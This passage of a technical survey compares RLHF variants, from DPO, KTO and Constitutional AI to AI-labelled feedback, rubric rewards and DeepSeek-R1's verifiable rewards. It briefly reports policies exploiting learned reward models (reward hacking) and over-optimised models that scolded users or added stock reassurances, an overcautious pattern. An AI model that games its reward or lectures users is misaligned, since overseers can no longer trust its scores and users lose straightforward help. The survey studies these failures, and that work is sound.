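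In a controlled test, the researchers trained explicit and implicit reward models to prefer responses that agreed with a statement over responses that disagreed. Both ranked the original responses perfectly. When the researchers reworded the responses, the explicit models were still always right, but the implicit ones were right only about 2% of the time. Guessing would have scored 50%, so the implicit models were consistently ranking the wrong response higher. Their rewards depend on token probabilities, and because the probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1, raising the probability of one way of agreeing can lower the probability of another. An explicit model's scalar head instead scores a representation of the whole text, which is similar for two wordings of the same answer.

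Ordinary preference data produced a milder version of the same pattern. In tests with six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, explicit reward models were more accurate than implicit ones on familiar kinds of conversation and on responses that GPT-4.1 had paraphrased or translated. The implicit ones were equally or more accurate on mathematics and code, which were new subjects. So the implicit reward is less reliable at scoring the same quality in different words, but it is not worse everywhere.

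An implicit reward model can learn to recognise good answers without learning to produce them. Razin and colleagues showed this with Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start, which are easy to check but hard to find. The implicit model distinguished correct routes from incorrect ones 99.3% of the time, slightly more often than the explicit model, but could not produce a single correct route. This is evidence against some researchers' suspicion that implicit reward models struggle because they must learn to do both.

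This rules out the suspected explanation for that task, but it also shows that a model with a low DPO loss can rank answers almost perfectly and still be unable to produce the better kind. The result is compatible with Swamy and colleagues' account, in which a separate reward model helps because judging answers can be simpler to learn than producing them.

### Iterative DPO

Iterative DPO brings fresh outputs back without PPO. In Xu and colleagues' version, each round has four steps.

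1. The current policy writes several responses to each prompt.
2. A separate reward model labels which are better.
3. DPO trains the policy on the new pairs.
4. The trained policy becomes the reference policy for the next round.

People could supply the labels in the second step, in which case the method would not need a separate reward model. Xu and colleagues compared this method with offline DPO and with their tuned version of PPO.

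| Measure | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score for dialogue from an independent reward model | 0.532 | 0.611 | 0.678 | 0.718 |
| Safe responses | 52.1% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| Helpfulness, relative to a published model | −2.12 | −2.86 | −2.96 | +1.69 |
| Hard programming problems solved | 15.2% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

In dialogue, iterative DPO closed more than half of the gap between DPO and PPO. When GPT-4 compared responses, it preferred PPO to iterative DPO in 36% of cases and iterative DPO to PPO in 28%, and rated the rest as ties. Iterative DPO matched PPO on safety but gave less helpful answers.

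The programming results are less decisive than they look. PPO's reward came from running the programs rather than from a model of human judgment. The DPO model also wrote meaningless fragments of code, which suggests that its training failed altogether. More generally, Xu and colleagues put great effort into tuning PPO, and their experiments show that tuning can greatly change the results.

DPO was also more sensitive to the model it started from. With a model trained on general instructions, it reached a safety rate of 55.4%. Fine-tuning that model first on safe responses from the preference dataset raised the rate to 71.8%. PPO reached 99.5% without this extra stage. Iterative DPO addresses the mismatch between the model's outputs and the preference data by collecting preference pairs from the model's own responses.

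### Another solution or a different method?

Rafailov and colleagues present DPO as another way to solve the RLHF problem. DPO and RLHF do have the same optimum if the Bradley-Terry model holds, the data are unlimited and cover every response, and the policy can represent any distribution. On this view, the RL stage is just one way to reach that optimum.

Xu, Song, Tang and their colleagues treat DPO as a different method because those conditions don't hold in practice. With limited data, many policies fit the comparisons equally well, and the two procedures differ in which one they produce. Song and colleagues note that the equivalence claim usually assumes an implicit reward that is correct for every response, which no amount of ordinary supervised learning guarantees.

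The second view has more support as an account of what training produces, but that doesn't make PPO essential. Tang and colleagues used the same loss for both methods they compared, and Swamy and colleagues used DPO for both, so the gaps they found came from the data the policy trained on, not from the choice between RL and a classification loss. A team that replaces PPO with iterative DPO still extends people's comparisons to the policy's new responses and trains on the results. A team that uses offline DPO skips that step and relies on the old pairs to steer the policy correctly on responses that nobody has checked.

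## Is it still RLHF when the feedback is not a human comparison?

Offline DPO changes how a team uses human comparisons. A team can also replace the comparisons themselves with another kind of human judgment, an AI judge, or a program that checks the answer.

### Good-or-bad labels

Users of a chat product normally see one response at a time, so a thumbs-up or thumbs-down is easier to collect than a comparison. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) train a policy directly on these labels in *KTO*. The name stands for Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, after the two psychologists who developed prospect theory, which holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point and feel losses more strongly.

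Let $u = \log(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x))$, which is DPO's implicit reward without the factor $\beta$, and let $z_0$ be the average of $u$ over the policy's own responses, which equals the KL divergence from the reference policy. The loss for one labelled response is

$$\ell = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\big[1 - \sigma(\beta(u - z_0))\big] & \text{if the label is "good"} \\ \lambda_U\,\big[1 - \sigma(\beta(z_0 - u))\big] & \text{if the label is "bad".} \end{cases}$$

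Training pushes good responses above the reference point $z_0$ and bad ones below it. The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ compensate when one kind of label is rarer. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that giving the good responses equal or slightly greater total weight usually works better, although prospect theory implies that the bad ones should get more.

KTO also learns much less than DPO from surprising labels. It weights each example's gradient in proportion to $\sigma(v)(1-\sigma(v))$, where $v$ is the number inside $\sigma$. This factor peaks at 0.25 when $v = 0$ and falls to 0.007 when $v = -5$, where the label strongly contradicts the policy. DPO's weight for an equally surprising comparison is 0.99. KTO is therefore less affected by mistaken labels, but it also learns little from difficult examples that are labelled correctly.

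With models of 1 to 30 billion parameters, KTO matched or beat DPO. But the researchers made most of the labels by splitting comparisons, calling the winner good and the loser bad. To remove the pairing, they also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on only one response per prompt, which cut the data by 72%. GPT-4 preferred this model's answers to the supervised targets 63.1% of the time, compared with 60.0% for DPO on the full pairs. The margins of error were almost four points, so the result shows that KTO can work without pairs, but not that it is better than DPO. It also doesn't show how consistently people give good-or-bad labels when they see only one response. A strict rater will call more responses bad, and $z_0$ can't correct for that because it depends on the policy, not the rater.

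KTO still relies on people's ability to judge what they can't specify, and it can improve on imitation, but it doesn't use comparisons. Like offline DPO, it has no separate reward model to score new responses.

### Corrections and comments as choices

A person can also edit a response, explain what is wrong with it, or switch a robot off. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, propose one model for all of these. They treat every piece of feedback as a choice from a set of options, which the person may never have seen listed. A grounding function $\psi$ translates each option into the behaviour it stands for. If $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of options, the probability of choosing $c$ is

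$$P(c \mid r, \mathcal{C}) = \frac{\exp\!\big(\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \psi(c)}[r(\xi)]\big)}{\sum_{c' \in \mathcal{C}} \exp\!\big(\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \psi(c')}[r(\xi)]\big)},$$

where $\xi$ is a stretch of behaviour, $r$ is the reward the person has in mind, and $\gamma$ measures how reliably the person picks the better option. The types of feedback differ only in their options and their grounding:

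- *Comparison.* The options are two clips, and each stands for itself. With $\gamma = 1$, the formula is the Bradley-Terry model.
- *Physical correction.* The options are all the ways the person could have pushed the robot. Each push stands for the robot's path, bent smoothly to pass through the new position.
- *Off switch.* Pressing it stands for the path so far followed by standing still. Leaving it alone stands for the path the robot was about to take.
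- *Instruction.* The options are all the instructions the person might have given, and each stands for every path that fits it.
- *Praise or punishment.* Praise stands for what the robot did, and punishment for what the person had expected it to do.

In the last case, the probability of praise is $\sigma(\gamma[r(\text{actual}) - r(\text{expected})])$. KTO's loss contains an expression of the same form, with $z_0$ in place of $r(\text{expected})$.

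The model can also treat a written comment as evidence. Suppose we don't know whether readers of the earlier summaries care about key points or length, and a reader can send either "cover at least four key points" or "write at least 80 words". Summaries A and E fit the first comment, while A, E and the padded summary F fit the second. If readers care about key points, the average rewards of the two groups are 1.73 and 1.16, so with $\gamma = 1$ a reader sends the first comment 64% of the time. If they care about length, the averages are 1.73 and 1.85, and a reader sends it 47% of the time. One request for key points therefore multiplies the odds that readers care about them by 1.36, and ten independent requests multiply the odds by more than 20.

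The calculation depends on a guess about what else the reader might have written. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong guess can lead to a worse reward, possibly worse than one a designer would have written by hand. They don't expect the model to cover every type of feedback.

When a team fits a reward to corrections and comments, three of the four ideas still apply: people judge, the fitted reward scores new behaviour, and RL can go beyond what anyone has shown. The model includes comparison as a special case. But it doesn't define what counts as RLHF, because it also covers demonstrations, which it treats as a choice among everything the person could have done, and even hand-written rewards, which it treats as a designer's choice among possible formulas.

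### Constitutional AI

The next departure from the original method is to replace the human judge. In Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), people still judged which responses were more helpful, but a language model judged which were less harmful, using 16 written principles that the team called a constitution. The procedure has six steps.

1. A model that RLHF has trained only to be helpful answers 182,831 prompts designed to draw out harmful content. People wrote 42,496 of these prompts, and a language model wrote the rest.
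2. The same model criticises its answer according to a randomly chosen principle, then rewrites it. This happens four times for each prompt.
3. Supervised fine-tuning trains a pretrained model on the rewritten answers, together with ordinary helpful ones.
4. The fine-tuned model writes two responses to each harmful prompt. A feedback model reads both along with a randomly chosen principle, and its probabilities for the answers "A" and "B" become the label.
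5. The team trains a reward model on these 182,831 AI comparisons and 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness.
6. RL trains the fine-tuned model against this reward model.

The label in the fourth step is a probability, which worked much better than recording a simple win. When the feedback model reasoned before choosing, its probabilities moved close to 0% or 100%, and the policy learned to give more extreme responses. The team fixed this by limiting the probabilities to 40–60%.

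Crowdworkers judged the resulting models less harmful than models trained on human harmlessness labels. Part of this gap reflects a change of goal. The crowdworkers had instructions to prefer a response that explained its objection over an evasive one, whereas the team had asked the earlier labelers only for the more harmless response, so they had often chosen evasive refusals. This change of goal also illustrates a benefit of the method, because a team can revise a principle by rewriting a sentence instead of collecting new human comparisons.

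AI feedback did not prevent over-optimisation. With too much training, the models scolded users or added stock reassurances to most answers to harmful prompts. Rewriting the principles to discourage such reactions seemed to help.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) says that using a feedback model in place of human comparisons changes the source of the labels but not the optimisation objective. These methods still compare outputs, generalise a reward from the comparisons, and use RL to improve the model. People no longer judge whether individual outputs are harmful, but they choose the principles and write a few worked examples for the feedback model.

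### AI labels against human labels

Bai and colleagues mixed the two kinds of feedback, so their results don't show how AI labels perform alone. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) compared AI and human labels directly on three tasks. They had PaLM 2 Large, a Google language model, label the same kinds of response pairs that people had labelled, and showed it each pair in both orders to reduce its bias towards one position. They then trained one reward model on the AI labels and another on the human labels, and used each to train a copy of a much smaller PaLM 2 model. People evaluated the results.

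| Measure | Human labels | AI labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: reward model's agreement with held-out human choices | 79.3% | 74.2% |
| Summaries: policy preferred to the supervised model | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful dialogue: reward model's agreement | 76.0% | 67.8% |
| Helpful dialogue: policy preferred to the supervised model | 64% | 63% |
| Harmless dialogue: reward model's agreement | 72.1% | 69.7% |
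| Harmless dialogue: responses rated harmless | 76% | 88% |

On every task, the reward models trained on AI labels matched human choices less often than those trained on human labels. Even so, the resulting policies were about equally good on two tasks, and the AI-trained policy was better on the third. When people compared summaries from the two policies directly, they preferred the AI-trained policy's summaries 50% of the time, or 47% after a correction for length.

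The mismatch arose partly because the held-out test choices came from the same dataset as the human training labels, so a reward model trained on those labels could gain accuracy by learning the annotators' habits. Lee and colleagues also found that accuracy was a poor guide to policy quality among reward models trained on AI labels. A simple prompt produced a reward model that was 77.9% accurate on summaries, compared with 74.2% for a detailed prompt with reasoning, but the detailed prompt led to the better policy.

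They also tried removing the reward model. In this version, a language model rates each new response during RL, and the reward is the average rating weighted by the model's probabilities:

$$s(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i\,P(i \mid y, x),$$

rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. People preferred its summaries to those of a policy whose reward model had learned from the same small judge 60% of the time, or 56% after the length correction. Something still has to score responses that no person has judged, but here that ability comes from the judge's general training and not from a model fitted to comparisons.

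Lee and colleagues estimate that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. However, *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes AI feedback as low in noise but high in bias, and human feedback as the reverse. This is a weakness of AI labels because collecting more labels averages out noise but not bias. Human labels can be biased too, as when raters approved persuasive wrong answers, so the difference is one of degree.

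### Judging safety research

Language models can judge summaries easily. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) uses proposals for AI safety research, which are much harder to judge, since no experiment or formula quickly shows which one is better. Ten researchers scored 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals on which a researcher was confident and saw a clear difference.

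Other researchers' scores matched these choices an estimated 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5, the best model tested as of August 2026, matched them 60% of the time, and nearly every other model's result was statistically indistinguishable from chance. Because there are so few pairs, each model's figure is uncertain by about ten points either way. The labels also measure researchers' taste, not whether the research would have succeeded. Before discussion and filtering, researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time.

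The models' errors were partly systematic. Changing the order of two proposals could shift a model's stated probability by as much as 25 points, and other AI judges are similarly sensitive to format. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although their instructions included the researchers' guidance not to focus on this. On the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question, hiding the question raised accuracy by 17 points. Baig and colleagues did not train a policy on these judgments, but RL against such a judge would presumably favour proposals that echo the question.

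*Beyond Better Ideas* (2026) found a related problem in scientific proposals generally. GPT-4.1's scores were nearly as close to a human panel's as an individual reviewer's were, but its ranking of proposals correlated with the panel's at only 0.42, compared with 0.57 for individual reviewers. A judge can therefore give scores at about the right level and still rank the wrong proposal higher, and ranking errors matter more for training.

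### Written rubrics

A rubric breaks a judgment into criteria that a model checks one at a time. In a simple version, each criterion $j$ has a weight $w_j$, the model decides whether the response meets it ($c_j = 1$) or not ($c_j = 0$), and the reward is

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\,c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

Suppose the rubric for the earlier article gives one point for each of five key points, two for containing no invented claims, and one for staying within 90 words. Summary A scores 7 out of 8, B scores 5, E scores 7 and the padded summary F scores 4. F gets the lowest score here, whereas the reward model based on length scored it too highly because of its padding. But A and E tie, although readers preferred E, because E gains a point for covering one more key point and loses one for exceeding 90 words. Someone has to choose the weights, and comparisons would be one way to check them.

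Rubrics put part of the goal back in writing. A program can count 90 words, but deciding whether a summary covers a key point still takes judgment. For criteria like that, training still relies on judgment, as in RLHF, but a model is the judge. The judge can score new responses with or without comparing them, and RL can still improve on demonstrations.

Human explanations can serve a similar purpose for a single prompt. In *PrivacyAlign*, Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) collected judgments from 599 annotators about AI agents that draft messages using someone's private data. For each of 1,350 pairs of responses, annotators chose the one they preferred, marked whether each response leaked something sensitive or left out something relevant, and explained why. Two annotators judging the same pair chose the same response 78.1% of the time.

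In Tamber and colleagues' method, an AI judge receives the human annotations for a prompt before it compares the policy's new responses to that prompt during RL. It scores every pair in both orders, from −2 to +2, and a response's reward is its average margin over the others in its group. The policies matched human privacy norms better after this training. In some cases the method also worked better than a reward model trained on all the annotations, which does not have the annotations for the current prompt when it scores a response. The method keeps all four ideas, since people compare outputs and a model extends their judgments to new ones, even though an AI system produces every reward.

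### Verifiable rewards

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards keeps the RLHF objective but replaces the reward model with checks that match a final answer to the known one or run code against tests. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, used this method to train R1-Zero from a pretrained model with no supervised fine-tuning. The policy wrote 16 answers to each question for GRPO to compare. The reward gave equal weight to a correct answer and to putting the reasoning between the required markers.

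On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for school students, accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The DeepSeek team avoided learned reward models for reasoning because it had seen policies exploit them during large-scale RL. Retraining the reward model would also have taken a lot of computing and complicated the process.

Only the last of the four ideas clearly remains. R1-Zero had no demonstrations of reasoning to surpass, but it improved far beyond its starting point by trying answers and having the good ones reinforced. Nobody had to judge or compare its outputs, and no reward model had to generalise, since the checker can score any answer directly. Checking is still easier than solving, but here a program does the checking instead of a person. The training resembles RLHF because it uses the same kind of optimiser and penalty, but there is no longer a reason to ask people for feedback because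 a usable formula for success exists.

The formula covers only what the program checks. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, and the model had limited ability to write and answer open-ended questions.

### How developers combine the signals

DeepSeek solved this by adding the other signals back. R1's training began with fine-tuning on thousands of examples of readable reasoning. A first round of RL rewarded correct answers and added a bonus equal to the share of words in the intended language. The bonus slightly lowered performance, but the team kept it because it made the text easier for people to read. After another round of supervised fine-tuning, a second round of RL combined rule-based rewards for reasoning with two reward models for everything else.

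- The helpfulness model learned from 66,000 comparisons, all judged by DeepSeek-V3, an earlier language model. It judged each pair four times with the order chosen at random, and the team kept only clear differences and balanced the lengths of winners and losers.
- The safety model learned from responses to 106,000 prompts, each labelled "safe" or "unsafe" according to written guidelines.

R1's training relied mostly on checkable answers. Its general rewards used labels on individual responses for safety and comparisons made by an AI for helpfulness. The second round used the preference rewards only in the last 400 of its 1,700 steps, because training on them for longer could lead to reward hacking.

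Newer models appear to use rubrics where programs can't check the answer. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4 used rubric-guided data and a generative reward model, which writes out its assessment, for tasks that are hard to verify. GLM-5, from the Chinese company Zhipu, used criteria such as creativity and consistency over long dialogues for chat and role-playing data. The survey also reports that developers often document these practices only partly, so it is hard to establish how much of the final reward comes from human judgment.

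Robotics researchers also combine written and learned rewards. Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated off-road robot to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. A hand-written reward covered progress and collisions. For 350 pairs of routes, human feedback recorded which was better and gave reasons such as "safe clearance" or "shorter path". A small network learned to predict both the choice and the reasons, using the Bradley-Terry model for the choice, and its score joined the written reward:

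$$r_{\text{total}} = r_{\text{task}} + 0.2\,r_{\text{human}}.$$

The robot reached the goal safely in 77.5% of runs, up from 67.5% with the written reward alone. This comparison covers only four simulated scenes and doesn't separate the effect of the reasons from that of the choices. But the human part of the reward has the same role as in 2017, describing how the robot should move, which the task reward left partly open.

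### The variants compared

In the table below, the narrow definition is the InstructGPT recipe. The broad definition, from Kaufmann and colleagues, is that human feedback defines the objective of an RL agent. An asterisk marks where the two disagree. Constitutional AI meets each definition only for helpfulness. It is unclear whether rubrics meet the broad definition, because a developer can either write one in advance, which is closer to specifying a goal than to giving feedback, or build one from people's comments on actual outputs.

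| Method | Source of judgment | Form of judgment | Reward | Optimiser | RLHF? (narrow / broad) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | People | Rankings split into pairs | Learned model | PPO | Yes / yes |
| The 2017 loop | People | Comparisons of clips | Learned model | A2C or TRPO | No / yes* |
| KTO | People | Good or bad | Implicit in the policy | Direct training on labels | No / yes* |
| Corrections and comments | People | Edits, pushes or words | Inferred from the choice | Any suitable RL algorithm | No / yes* |
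| Robot navigation (Nayak and colleagues) | People, plus a written formula | Comparisons with reasons | Learned model plus task reward | RL | No / yes* |
| *PrivacyAlign* | AI guided by human annotations | Comparisons with explanations | Average margin over other responses | RL | No / yes* |
| Constitutional AI | People for helpfulness, AI for harmlessness | Comparisons | Learned model | RL, as in the team's RLHF | Partly / partly |
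| AI labels (Lee and colleagues) | AI | Comparisons | Learned model | REINFORCE | No / no |
| Direct AI scoring (Lee and colleagues) | AI | Rating from 1 to 10 | The judge's rating | REINFORCE | No / no |
| Rubric rewards | AI applying written criteria | Verdict on each criterion | Weighted total | Any suitable RL algorithm | No / unclear |
| Verifiable rewards (R1-Zero) | Program | Correct or incorrect, plus format | Fixed rule | GRPO | No / no |
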